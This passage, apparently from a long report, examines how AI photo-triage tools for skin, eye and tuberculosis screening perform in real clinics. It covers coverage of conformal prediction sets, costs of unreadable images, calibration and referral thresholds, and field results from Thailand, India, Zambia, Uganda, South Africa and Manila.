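A triage service would also have to turn each set into a decision, for example by clearing a patient only if every diagnosis in the set is harmless. If the model only distinguishes "benign" from "malignant", a set containing both gives no guidance. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could meet a 90% target by returning both answers for 90% of patients and the wrong answer for the other 10%, which would make every definite answer wrong. When they grouped seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets were uninformative.

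### Why the promise fails in a different clinic

The calculation assumes that new patients are like the calibration cases. If the model assigns lower probabilities to correct diagnoses in photographs from a new phone, more than 10% of patients will score above the cut-off, and their sets will omit the disease they have.

A different mix of patients can have the same effect. In an invented example from Mehrtens and colleagues, 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, and the sets include the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients. Overall coverage is 90.5%, so the system meets its target. If a clinic with only black patients used the same system, and nothing else changed, coverage would be 62%.

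Coverage is also uneven on real skin images. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests on dermoscope images, it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. Kaur's team aimed for 90% coverage on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection with 114 skin conditions, and achieved it overall, but coverage was 86% for the worst-served skin type. The gap is modest, although the calibration and test images came from the same collection, so the test did not include a change of clinic. The prediction sets contained 27 conditions on average, too many to help a health worker.

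Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) tested a change of clinic in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*. They calibrated four models on dermoscope images, then tested them on Brazilian phone photographs covering five diagnoses. The target was 95% coverage, meaning that the set of diagnoses a model lists should include the right one 95% of the time. Standard conformal sets averaged 87% coverage, and only 72% with the worst model. The team's own method achieved 99.9%, but its sets listed an average of 4.99 of the five diagnoses, and a set that lists all five is always right but useless for triage. The method also declined to judge 32% of the photographs, and 83% with one of the models.

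Recalibrating the system with new cases from the clinic can restore the promised rate at which its sets include the correct diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this for microscope images of tissue, using 1,000 images from the new hospitals. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, set aside separate calibration images for two skin collections, 1,488 from mostly white patients and 985 from Asian patients. A village clinic is unlikely to have hundreds of photographs with confirmed diagnoses. Even if it did, the recalibrated sets might still be too long to use.

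### What happened in Thai clinics

An early study of a Google system for diabetic retinopathy in Thailand shows how abstention affects a working clinic. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

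For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. The software rejected more than a fifth of the retinal images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Blur or dark areas could hide the parts of the retina that the software needed to analyze.

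The software also ran on remote servers, so clinics had to send each image over the internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some clinics had to reschedule appointments because of connection problems.

When the software rejected an image, nurses sometimes tried to retake or edit it. Patients whose images still failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not take time off work. This frustrated nurses, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected image.

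The researchers changed the study's rules in response. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that rejected images no longer led to automatic referral, and eye specialists began to review them alongside the patient's records. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it relied on a human reviewer.

Slow connections are now easier to avoid. A system tested in Pune, India, works offline, like SELENA+ in Tanzania, and runs entirely on a phone-based retinal camera. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) describes the study, which included 193 adults at an eye institute. The study excluded unreadable images, so it doesn't show how often the system would have to turn people away.

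Apps that guide the user and check quality immediately have also made retakes easier, because the patient is still in the room. Good equipment can almost eliminate unreadable images. In Spain's Retisalud programme, which used one fixed camera model under constant lighting, 99.8% of 1,996 images were readable (*Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*).

### What abstaining costs without a reviewer

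If the system declines to judge a photograph and no clinician can look at it, the patient has another photograph taken, travels to a specialist or gets no follow-up. Retaking a photograph of a mole takes a minute, but retaking one of an eye may require drops and a wait for them to work.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have eye disease that needs a specialist. The software cannot read the images of 200 people, about the same share as in Thailand, and 20 of them have the eye disease. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for images it can read. The last column assumes that 40% of people with the disease attend their referral appointment, similar to the figure from Tanzania.

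| What happens to the 200 people | Total referrals | People with the disease referred | People with the disease seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144 | 72 | 29 |
| All referred | 344 | 92 | 37 |
| Retake works for half, the rest referred | 262 | 91 | 36 |

Referring all 200 more than doubles the number of referrals, but only about eight more people with the disease see a specialist. Retakes avoid 82 of those referrals but lead to one more missed case, so they are worth trying first.

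The first row also shows why studies should count unreadable images. A study that excluded them would report a sensitivity of 90%, but the clinic would refer only 72 of the 100 people with the disease. Such exclusions are common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of low- and middle-income countries in which nearly 31 studies left out unreadable images.

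Retakes do not work for everyone. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 newly diagnosed people who had unreadable images at their first screening and no result from a backup examination. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% still had unreadable images. When photography fails, the Scottish programme offers an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for the eye. A clinic with no eye specialist nearby can't offer this, so for some of its patients, a system that declines to judge the photograph will have the same effect as one that misses the disease.

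### Who gets turned away?

Abstentions most clearly affect people with cataracts, which cloud the lens and block the camera's view of the retina. Six studies in the review of eye screening reported that cataracts or similar clouding made images harder to read, and cataracts caused all four unreadable images in the Retisalud study. The Scottish patients with unreadable images were also older, with an average age of 72. Drops can widen a small pupil but cannot clear a cloudy lens. A referral may still help these patients, since surgeons can remove cataracts.

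There is less evidence on dark skin. The Nigerian blood pressure app failed more often on the darkest skin, but it relied on much fainter colour signals than most photo triage does. A detector trained mostly on light skin could treat dark skin as unfamiliar and reject many ordinary images. Anthony and colleagues' results make an effect of colour plausible, but they come from tests with ink and colour charts, so they don't show how skin tone would affect abstentions.

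Abstention can also hide unequal performance. If a system declines to judge most of the difficult images of dark skin, its accuracy on the images it does judge may look the same for every skin type. Developers should therefore report how many people in each group received a result and how often those results were right.

Cheap cameras probably cause more abstentions too. In a community screening programme that used hand-held retinal cameras without pupil drops, expert graders could read only about 75% of images (*Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*). The Retisalud programme did not use drops either, and almost all its images were readable. The two programmes had different patients and may have defined "readable" differently, so the camera may explain only part of the gap. Better software alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because even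 experts could not read many of the hand-held images. A clinic comparing prices should include the cost of the extra journeys that a cheaper camera could cause.

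## How should the referral threshold be set?

When the software judges an image, the referral threshold determines who is sent for further care. Lowering it catches more people with the disease but also refers more people without it. The right balance depends on what a score means, how much harm each kind of error does, and how many referrals local services can handle. The best evidence comes from chest X-rays, because tuberculosis programmes in Africa and Asia have studied this choice more thoroughly than anyone using photographs.

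### Does a 20% score mean a 20% risk?

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the disease is present. Of 1,000 people to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 200 should have the disease. To check this, researchers run the model on patients whose diagnosis they know, group them by stated risk, and compare the average stated risk in each group with the share who have the disease. They often combine the gaps into one number:

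expected calibration error = Σ (people in the group ÷ all people) × |average stated risk − share with the disease|

A low average error in the stated risks can hide a serious error near the referral threshold, because most people in a screening programme have very low scores and the average mostly reflects them. Triage depends on the stated risks near the threshold, and checking those takes many patients. If 10 of 500 people with a stated risk of 2% have the disease, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

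A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If 6% of patients have cancer, a model that gives every patient a 6% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients who have cancer from those who don't.

Many products don't state a probability. For example, qXR, a computer-aided detection (CAD) product for tuberculosis, gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 1. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, used it to screen 52,835 people in and around health facilities, markets and villages near Kampala, Uganda. For most of the study, they asked everyone with a score of at least 0.1 for a sample of sputum, the mucus coughed up from the lungs. A laboratory then tested the sample with Xpert, a rapid test for the tuberculosis bacterium's DNA.

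| qXR score | People tested | Tested positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.29 | 3,342 | 0.8% |
| 0.3–0.49 | 1,245 | 2.2% |
| 0.5–0.69 | 782 | 3.1% |
| 0.7–0.89 | 700 | 4.4% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1,148 | 23.7% |

People with higher scores were more likely to have tuberculosis, but a score of 0.5 meant a risk of about 3%, and even the highest scores meant a risk of about 24%. Sung's team therefore fitted a curve that converts each score into a risk. A clinic needs a conversion like this to weigh the risk against the cost of a referral.

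### Weighing a miss against a needless referral

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Referring the patient is a mistake only if they are healthy, and clearing them is a mistake only if they are ill:

expected cost of referring = (1 − *p*) × C_FP

expected cost of clearing = *p* × C_FN

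Referring is better when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a case is 49 times as harmful as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2%, probability of disease. At that threshold, the clinic is willing to refer 49 healthy people to find one who is ill. The threshold rises to 10% if a miss is 9 times as harmful and falls to 1% if it is 99 times as harmful.

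The costs include harm to patients and others as well as money. A needless referral may cost a patient a day's wages and take an appointment from someone else. A miss may delay treatment or lead to death, and a patient with missed tuberculosis may also infect other people. Only harm that a referral would have prevented counts towards C_FN, so C_FN is lower where patients cannot get treatment. People can reasonably disagree about the ratio, and a rural clinic may need a different one from a city hospital.

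Developers usually choose a target sensitivity instead. In the DERM trial, for example, the target matched a published figure for dermatologists. This choice also implies how many unnecessary referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed case, although nobody has stated that number, and it changes when the software is used where the disease is rarer.

### Correcting for prevalence

Suppose a developer calibrated a skin cancer model on patients urgently referred in England, 6% of whom had cancer, and a village clinic where the prevalence is 0.5% now uses it. If the model estimates a village patient's risk at 20%, that estimate is too high, because it partly reflects the higher rate of cancer among the English patients.

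The correction is easiest with odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. The odds before anyone looks at the photograph, called the prior odds, depend only on prevalence. The photograph then multiplies them by a factor that depends on how much more common such an image is among people with the disease than among people without it. If that factor is the same in both places, only the prior odds need replacing:

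new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the 20% risk into odds | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Prior odds in England | 0.06 ÷ 0.94 | 0.0638 |
| Prior odds in the village | 0.005 ÷ 0.995 | 0.0050 |
| Correct the patient's odds | 0.25 × (0.0050 ÷ 0.0638) | 0.0197 |
| Turn the odds back into a risk | 0.0197 ÷ 1.0197 | 1.9% |

The patient's risk is just under the 2% threshold, so the village clinic would not refer them, while an English clinic with the same threshold would. Instead of adjusting the scores, the village clinic could raise its threshold to about 20.6%, which has the same effect. If it did neither, it would refer people whose real risk was as low as 0.16%, or about one in 620.

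The result depends on the local prevalence. If it were 1% instead of 0.5%, the same patient's risk would be 3.8%, and the clinic should refer them. Few village clinics know the prevalence of skin cancer among their patients to within a factor of two.

The correction also assumes that the disease, and the conditions found in people without it, look the same in both places. The Ugandan study shows how this assumption can fail. About 0.8% of participants aged 40 and over and 0.7% of younger participants had confirmed tuberculosis, so correcting for prevalence would hardly change anybody's score. Yet among people with scores of 0.9 or more who gave sputum, 37% of those under 40 tested positive, compared with only 16% of the older group. Sung and colleagues think this is because older people have more lung conditions that resemble tuberculosis on an X-ray, including damage from earlier infections.

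The disease can also look different. Tuberculosis is harder to see in people with HIV because it is less likely to form cavities in their lungs. If a skin cancer model calibrated on English referrals mistook the village's many skin infections for cancer, its corrected risks would be too high.

### What WHO recommends for tuberculosis

In 2021, WHO conditionally recommended CAD software for people aged 15 and over, both for screening whole populations and for triaging people who come to a clinic. WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

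WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how an expert group compared three products with human readers, using three independent evaluations and without knowing the products' brand names. Each product's threshold was set to detect 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. At those thresholds, the software's specificity varied between settings. The human readers' accuracy also varied, and the two ranges overlapped enough that the group saw little difference between the software and the readers.

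The comparison shows that software can be about as accurate as a human reader when its threshold suits the patients, but a clinic installing the software does not know which threshold that is. WHO found that the accuracy of the same product at the same threshold varied substantially between settings, and it advises programmes to set the threshold separately for each product, place and population.

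In June 2025 WHO approved six products for detecting TB after FIND, a Geneva foundation, assessed them on an independent validation platform. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reproduces the announcement, which stresses that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. Follow-up is harder in most photo triage. A person flagged for TB can often give sputum on the spot, and a needless referral leads to one laboratory test, while a flagged skin lesion needs a dermatologist and perhaps a biopsy.

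### Why a score of 50 has no fixed meaning

Each company designs its own scale, so a score of 50 from one product isn't comparable to a 50 from another. Updates can also change a product's scale. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of one WHO-recommended product on the same X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam. The median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one.

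| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A programme that installed the update without changing its threshold would have ordered 36% more tests. The 570 extra tests would have found 17 more people with tuberculosis, about one for every 34 tests, so a programme with a 2% threshold might have welcomed the change. But nobody would have decided to make it, and the laboratory might not have had the capacity for the extra tests. Moving the threshold to 0.480 made the two versions almost equal.

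These figures would differ in a real screening programme, because the collection included only people who had already had a sputum test, usually because a radiologist had seen signs of tuberculosis. Codlin and colleagues say this makes the collection unsuitable for choosing a threshold. It does show that the same image can get a very different score after an update.

The right threshold also depends on where the software is used. With version 7 of CAD4TB, which scores X-rays from 0 to 100, the threshold that found 90% of people with tuberculosis was 5 in a group of South African studies and 9 in a national survey in neighbouring Lesotho. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* reports that the right threshold also differed between versions 6 and 7, and that results varied between X-ray machines.

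Even at one site, the same score can indicate different risks for different patients. In Uganda, the qXR score that corresponded to a 2% risk was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. Sung's team found that separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. The gain is small, but using separate thresholds takes almost no extra work where health workers already record age and sex.

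### Setting a threshold from local data

In April 2021, WHO published a guide to choosing a local threshold, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Tuberculosis programmes also use "calibration" to mean choosing a threshold from local results, which does not require the scores to be probabilities.

A programme first decides who will use the software and on which patients, since a threshold for a city hospital may not suit a village screening campaign. It then takes an X-ray and a sputum sample from every participant, whatever their score or symptoms. An online tool calculates the sensitivity and specificity of every possible threshold. Given the local prevalence and the price of a test, it also estimates how many cases each threshold would find and miss, and what the tests would cost.

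Testing everyone is expensive, but not testing people with low scores can make the sensitivity estimate unreliable. In Uganda, 83% of participants scored below 0.1, and none of them had a sputum test on the basis of their X-ray. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, which gives a sensitivity of 90% at a threshold of 0.1. If the true figure was 0.3%, the sensitivity was 75%.

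The number of participants depends on how precise the answer must be. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a programme needs:

people with the disease = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

The table shows how many people would need testing to find 138 cases. The costs use WHO's assumed price of $13 a test, and the times assume a laboratory that runs 30 tests a day, 20 days a month.

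| Prevalence | People to test | Cost of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 | 46 months |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 | 11.5 months |
| 10% | 1,380 | $17,940 | 2.3 months |

Even then, the true miss rate could be from 5% to 15%. Setting a separate threshold for people with HIV would require another 138 cases from that group.

Programmes can do a smaller study with 138 patients known to have tuberculosis and 138 people without it. WHO warns that such a sample may not represent the people the programme will screen. Patients from a clinic's records are usually sicker and have higher scores, so a threshold that catches 90% of them may miss many people in the community with early disease.

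### What different thresholds found in South Africa

In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) compared thresholds for CAD4TB version 7 using five studies of community screening in South Africa. They included 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without it, and checked the software's results against Xpert and sputum culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium.

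They then estimated what would happen if a programme screened 10,000 people, 100 of whom had tuberculosis. The maker's preset threshold was 50.

| | Sputum test for everyone | Threshold 5 | Threshold 24 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the software | n/a | 90.4% | 76.2% | 62.1% |
| Specificity of the software | n/a | 44.9% | 70.6% | 89.7% |
| Sputum tests | 10,000 | 5,545 | 2,987 | 1,082 |
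| People with tuberculosis found | 65 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| Healthy people wrongly diagnosed | 198 | 109 | 58 | 20 |
| Cost per person found and treated | $4,698 | $3,745 | $2,940 | $2,207 |

Testing everyone finds only 65 of the 100 because the estimate assumes that Xpert misses about a third of cases.

The cost of each additional case found is a better guide to setting the threshold than the average cost per case in the last row, which is lowest at the highest threshold. That average would usually fall further if the programme tested only the few people with the most obvious disease and missed everybody else. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 24 finds about nine more people at roughly $6,000 each, and lowering it from 24 to 5 finds another nine at about $8,000 each. Testing everyone finds six more at about $14,000 each.

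The 2% rule gives a strict answer here. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 24 takes about 200 extra tests for each extra case found, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is about 200 times as bad as a needless test. Lowering it to 5 requires a ratio of nearly 280. Those ratios may be reasonable for an infectious disease that can kill, and Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their costs leave out the people a missed patient would infect.

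The extra tests may also be fewer than the table suggests. Most of the people without tuberculosis in these studies had symptoms, a risk factor or an abnormal X-ray, so the software probably flagged a larger share of them than it would in the general population. In Uganda, where the calculation included everyone screened, specificity was 84% at a threshold that found an estimated 90% of cases. That estimate depends on the assumption about low scores.

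At 90% sensitivity, the software in South Africa fell well short of WHO's target of 70% specificity. It would also miss the 60% minimum that WHO (2025) has since set. Human experts who flagged any abnormality on the X-ray also fell short, with a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 49.8%. At almost the same sensitivity, the software had a specificity of 54.1%.

The software was less accurate for people with HIV (AUROC 0.76, compared with 0.85 for those without it), people over 55, people who had previously had tuberculosis and people without symptoms. A single threshold for everybody would therefore miss a larger share of cases in some groups than in others.

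Missing a tuberculosis patient matters more if that patient is likely to infect others. In a smaller analysis, 44 people probably had infectious tuberculosis. A threshold of 5 caught all of them, while a threshold of 17 caught 93% of them but only 80% of all tuberculosis cases. This suggests that the patients missed at 17 were less likely to infect others. But the definition of "infectious" included cavities visible on the X-ray, which made these patients easier for the software to find.

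### When the tests run out

If a threshold flags more people than the laboratory can test, a higher one may find more cases. Suppose the South African programme could run only 3,000 tests. At a threshold of 5, the software would flag 5,545 people, including 90 with tuberculosis. If the laboratory tested flagged people in order of arrival until the tests ran out, it would test only about 49 of the 90. At a threshold of 24, it could test everyone the software flagged, including 76 people with tuberculosis.

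A tuberculosis screening programme in Manila used its laboratory's capacity to set the threshold. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, screened people from a truck with an X-ray machine in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adjusted the threshold of the CAD4TB version 7 software over a year. The laboratory could take 30 referrals a day from the software and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them (30 ÷ 87).

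Before the software arrived, the charity's radiologists referred 35% of people. The team ran the software on 641 of their earlier X-rays and found that a threshold of 27 would refer the same share. The team started with a threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases, then raised it twice.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive sputum tests | Positive tests as a share of people screened |
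|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (first two weeks) | 88 | 37.5% | 2 of 32 | 2.3% |
| 28 (about eight months) | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 of 2,585 | 4.9% |
| 32 (July to October 2023) | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 of 1,377 | 4.2% |

Little evidence supported the first change. The software had referred 33 of 88 people when the limit would have allowed about 30, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

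The second change had much better support. Among people who scored from 28 to 31, whom the change would affect, only 1.5% of tests were positive, compared with 3.5% among those who scored from 32 to 35. A programme that used the 2% rule would have made the same choice. The overall rate at a threshold of 28 was about 15%, which could make the threshold look too high already, but that average includes people with very high scores.

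The team estimated that raising the threshold to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases. The share of screened people who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, more than the higher threshold would explain. The truck visited different neighbourhoods over the year, so the later group may have had less tuberculosis.

Nobody knows how many cases the software missed below the threshold, because people with low scores gave sputum only if they had symptoms. Staff could also overrule the software. One staff member said they were lucky to have a radiologist who could disagree with a low score and refer the person anyway. A clinic without such a radiologist would depend much more on the threshold.

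A programme can also increase its capacity, as the charity did when it bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them. A programme that has to set its threshold above the level given by the cost rule has a good argument for buying more tests, because it can estimate how many people it is missing for lack of them.

### The maker's threshold or a local one?

In the three programmes that compared the manufacturer's recommended threshold with a lower one, the recommended threshold would have missed many more people. Clinics that use it could, however, avoid the work of setting their own.

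| Programme | Missed at the maker's threshold | Missed at a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, CAD4TB | 38% (threshold 50) | 10% (threshold 5) |
| Uganda, qXR | 21% (threshold 0.5) | 10% (threshold 0.1) |
| Manila, CAD4TB | 26% (threshold 60) | 2% (threshold 32) |

The Manila figures cover only cases that scored at least 28, so the true miss rates were probably higher. The Ugandan figures depend on the assumption about people with low scores. The lower thresholds also required about five times as many tests in South Africa and nearly three times as many in Manila. The maker's threshold is unclear, since Scott and colleagues give 50 for CAD4TB version 7 and Carnimeo and colleagues give 60.

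Vijayan, Nair and colleagues (2026), who all work for Qure.ai, the manufacturer of qXR, accept some of this criticism. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, they acknowledge that one preset threshold may not suit every population.

Still, a fixed threshold has advantages. A clinic can use it from the first day, without waiting for a laboratory study that might take a year and could be made obsolete by an update. Results from different clinics are easier to compare. A small clinic that adjusts its own threshold may also be reacting to chance, as Manila may have been when it made its first change. A manager under pressure to cut costs might also raise an adjustable threshold, because he or she can see the money saved but not the patients missed.

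A national programme could avoid most of these problems by choosing a threshold for each software version and type of setting, then giving those thresholds to all its clinics. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the evidence, recommends short local studies to confirm that a threshold reaches its target sensitivity, and new checks after substantial updates. Where a short study is impossible, a programme can reasonably start by matching the referral rate of local readers, as in Manila. This keeps the number of referrals manageable but does not show that the software refers the right people.

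A local threshold would be harder to set for skin cancer, which is rare in most places and has no confirmatory test as cheap as the $13 sputum test. It would be more practical for diabetic eye disease, which is much more common among the people screened and which an expert can grade remotely from the photographs. A programme that found the disease in 10% of patients would need to examine about 1,380 patients to find 138 cases.

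## What has routine use in eye screening shown?

AI photo triage has been used with real patients more in eye screening than in any other field. Google's ARDA system has screened more than 600,000 people with diabetes in southern India, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). But in almost every study, a clinician also looked at the images or examined the patients, so there is much more evidence about the software's accuracy than about what happens when nobody checks its results.

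### From photograph to referral

Specialists grade diabetic retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new blood vessels grow and can bleed. Specialists also look for macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina that can occur at any stage. Most programmes refer people who have macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy ("referable" disease). Severe retinopathy, proliferative retinopathy and macular oedema threaten sight.

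The software therefore has to answer one yes-or-no question about one disease, using a scale that specialists had already agreed on. Screening programmes had also collected many graded photographs. Google trained ARDA on more than 130,000 images, and the developers of SELENA+ used 76,370 from Singapore's programme. Clinics already know whom to photograph, because everyone with diabetes needs the check. A false alarm usually leads only to an extra eye examination.

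A fundus camera, which photographs the back of the eye, also helps because it supplies its own light through the pupil and shows roughly the same area of retina each time. This removes most of the variation in lighting, distance and framing that affects phone pictures of skin. Images still vary with pupil size, cataracts and camera model.

Hand-held fundus cameras bring back some of the variation. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested software from Singapore on 20,489 eyes that field workers had photographed in homes across India without pupil-dilating drops. The software, which had been trained on images taken through dilated pupils, labelled only 63% of the eyes with referable disease as referable, although it may have classed some of the others as unreadable. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*,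 a system trained on hand-held images from India reached a sensitivity of 94%, but its test images came from the same 20 sites as its training images.

### The IDx-DR trial

In the US trial of IDx-DR, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7% after statistical adjustment. The software missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, but with so few cases, the true miss rate for that stage could be as high as 17%.

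Macular oedema was harder to judge from photographs. The trial also used optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures retinal thickness. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, only six of whom expert graders had identified from photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps because many had other signs of retinopathy. A study that relies on photographs alone will therefore miss some macular oedema, and won't record an error when the software misses it too.

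The software could not read the images of 33 of the 852 people with a completed expert grading (3.9%), and ten of those 33 had the disease. The clinics would catch 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) if they referred all 33, but 173 (83%) if they sent them home. Another 40 people had no completed expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would fall to 80.7% if the software had been wrong about all 40.

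A human examination might well have missed more. The trial's report cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye had a sensitivity of 33% to 73% against the same grading standard.

An ophthalmologist might also notice other diseases. IDx-DR did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. The developers did not design it to find either disease, but a patient told that the eye test was negative may not know that.

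### Zambia and Thailand

Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence using deep learning*, 2019) tested SELENA+ on photographs of 1,574 people who had visited a mobile screening unit in five Zambian towns and cities in 2012. Retinal specialists provided the reference standard. With unreadable images counted as referable, sensitivity for referable disease was 92.3% and specificity was 89.0%.

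The software missed one of 171 eyes with severe or proliferative retinopathy, a sensitivity of 99.4%. The reported confidence interval of 99.2% to 99.7% is too narrow for so few eyes, and the true miss rate could be about 3%. Still, the software, which was trained in Singapore, worked well on photographs of African patients from one urban programme.

The Thai study came closer to normal use because patients got the software's result on the spot. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 people at nine primary care sites. They compared Google's software with the regional retinal specialists who also read each image, checking both against a reference standard set by a panel of retinal specialists.

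| Sight-threatening disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Regional specialists | 84.8% | 95.5% |

The software missed about nine in 100 people with sight-threatening disease, and the specialists missed about 15. The programme's usual graders are not retinal specialists, so they might have missed more. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an earlier study of 25,326 readable Thai images, the software detected 97% of referable disease and human graders detected 74%.

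These figures leave out some of the difficulties Beede's team saw in Thai clinics. The 2022 study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, and the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality, Retinal Physician reports. Altogether, 31.5% of patients needed a referral, for reasons including retinopathy, unreadable images and poor eyesight.

### More than 600,000 people in southern India

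Brant's team, from Google, its sister company Verily and Aravind Eye Hospital, checked how ARDA performed at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. About every three months they drew a random sample of images, and three US ophthalmologists graded each one. The final sample had one image from each of 4,537 patients, less than 1% of the people screened.

Among readable images, ARDA's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It rated four severe or proliferative cases as moderate, which also leads to a referral. All 146 people with severe or proliferative disease therefore met the criteria for referral, some only because ARDA could not read the image.

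This is probably the best evidence that a screening system can keep working for years after launch. However, finding no misses in 146 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease. At a miss rate of 2%, it would have sent home about 450 others with disease that serious.

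When macular oedema is included, ARDA failed to refer 3.7% of people with sight-threatening disease. The true figure may be higher, because the graders judged oedema from fatty deposits in the photographs, without OCT. The team also left out images on which the three graders could not agree. These were probably the hardest images, so excluding them may have made ARDA look more accurate.

ARDA classed 20.9% of the images as unreadable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. The share was 32.5% for people over 60 and 14.9% for everyone else. ARDA classed 947 images as unreadable and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674. An unreadable image led to a referral unless a second photograph worked, so poor images may have sent more people to an ophthalmologist than retinopathy did.

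### Do other products work as well?

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues invited five companies to have their software tested in public clinics in northern India (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*). One company declined, and the team dropped an FDA-approved product after early results showed low specificity. The remaining three products analysed photographs of 250 people. One product flagged 89% of eyes, while the human reference grader found retinopathy in 27%.

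The team chose the product with the best overall accuracy, which had 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity for any retinopathy. Its maker retrained it, and a community health centre in Punjab then used it to screen 343 people in 2022. It missed 23 of 109 eyes with referable disease and found only 9 of 34 with macular oedema.

The study reports that sensitivity for any retinopathy rose to 99.6% at the health centre. That cannot be right, because the software flagged only 124 eyes and the graders found retinopathy in 189. The numbers fit if sensitivity and specificity were swapped, which would make the sensitivity about 65%.

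The software also rarely failed to give a result. Human graders could not read the images of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software gave a result for 46 of the 50. At first, poor lighting and power problems made 26% of images unreadable. This share later fell well below 10%, partly because patients sat in dark rooms for at least two minutes to let their pupils widen.

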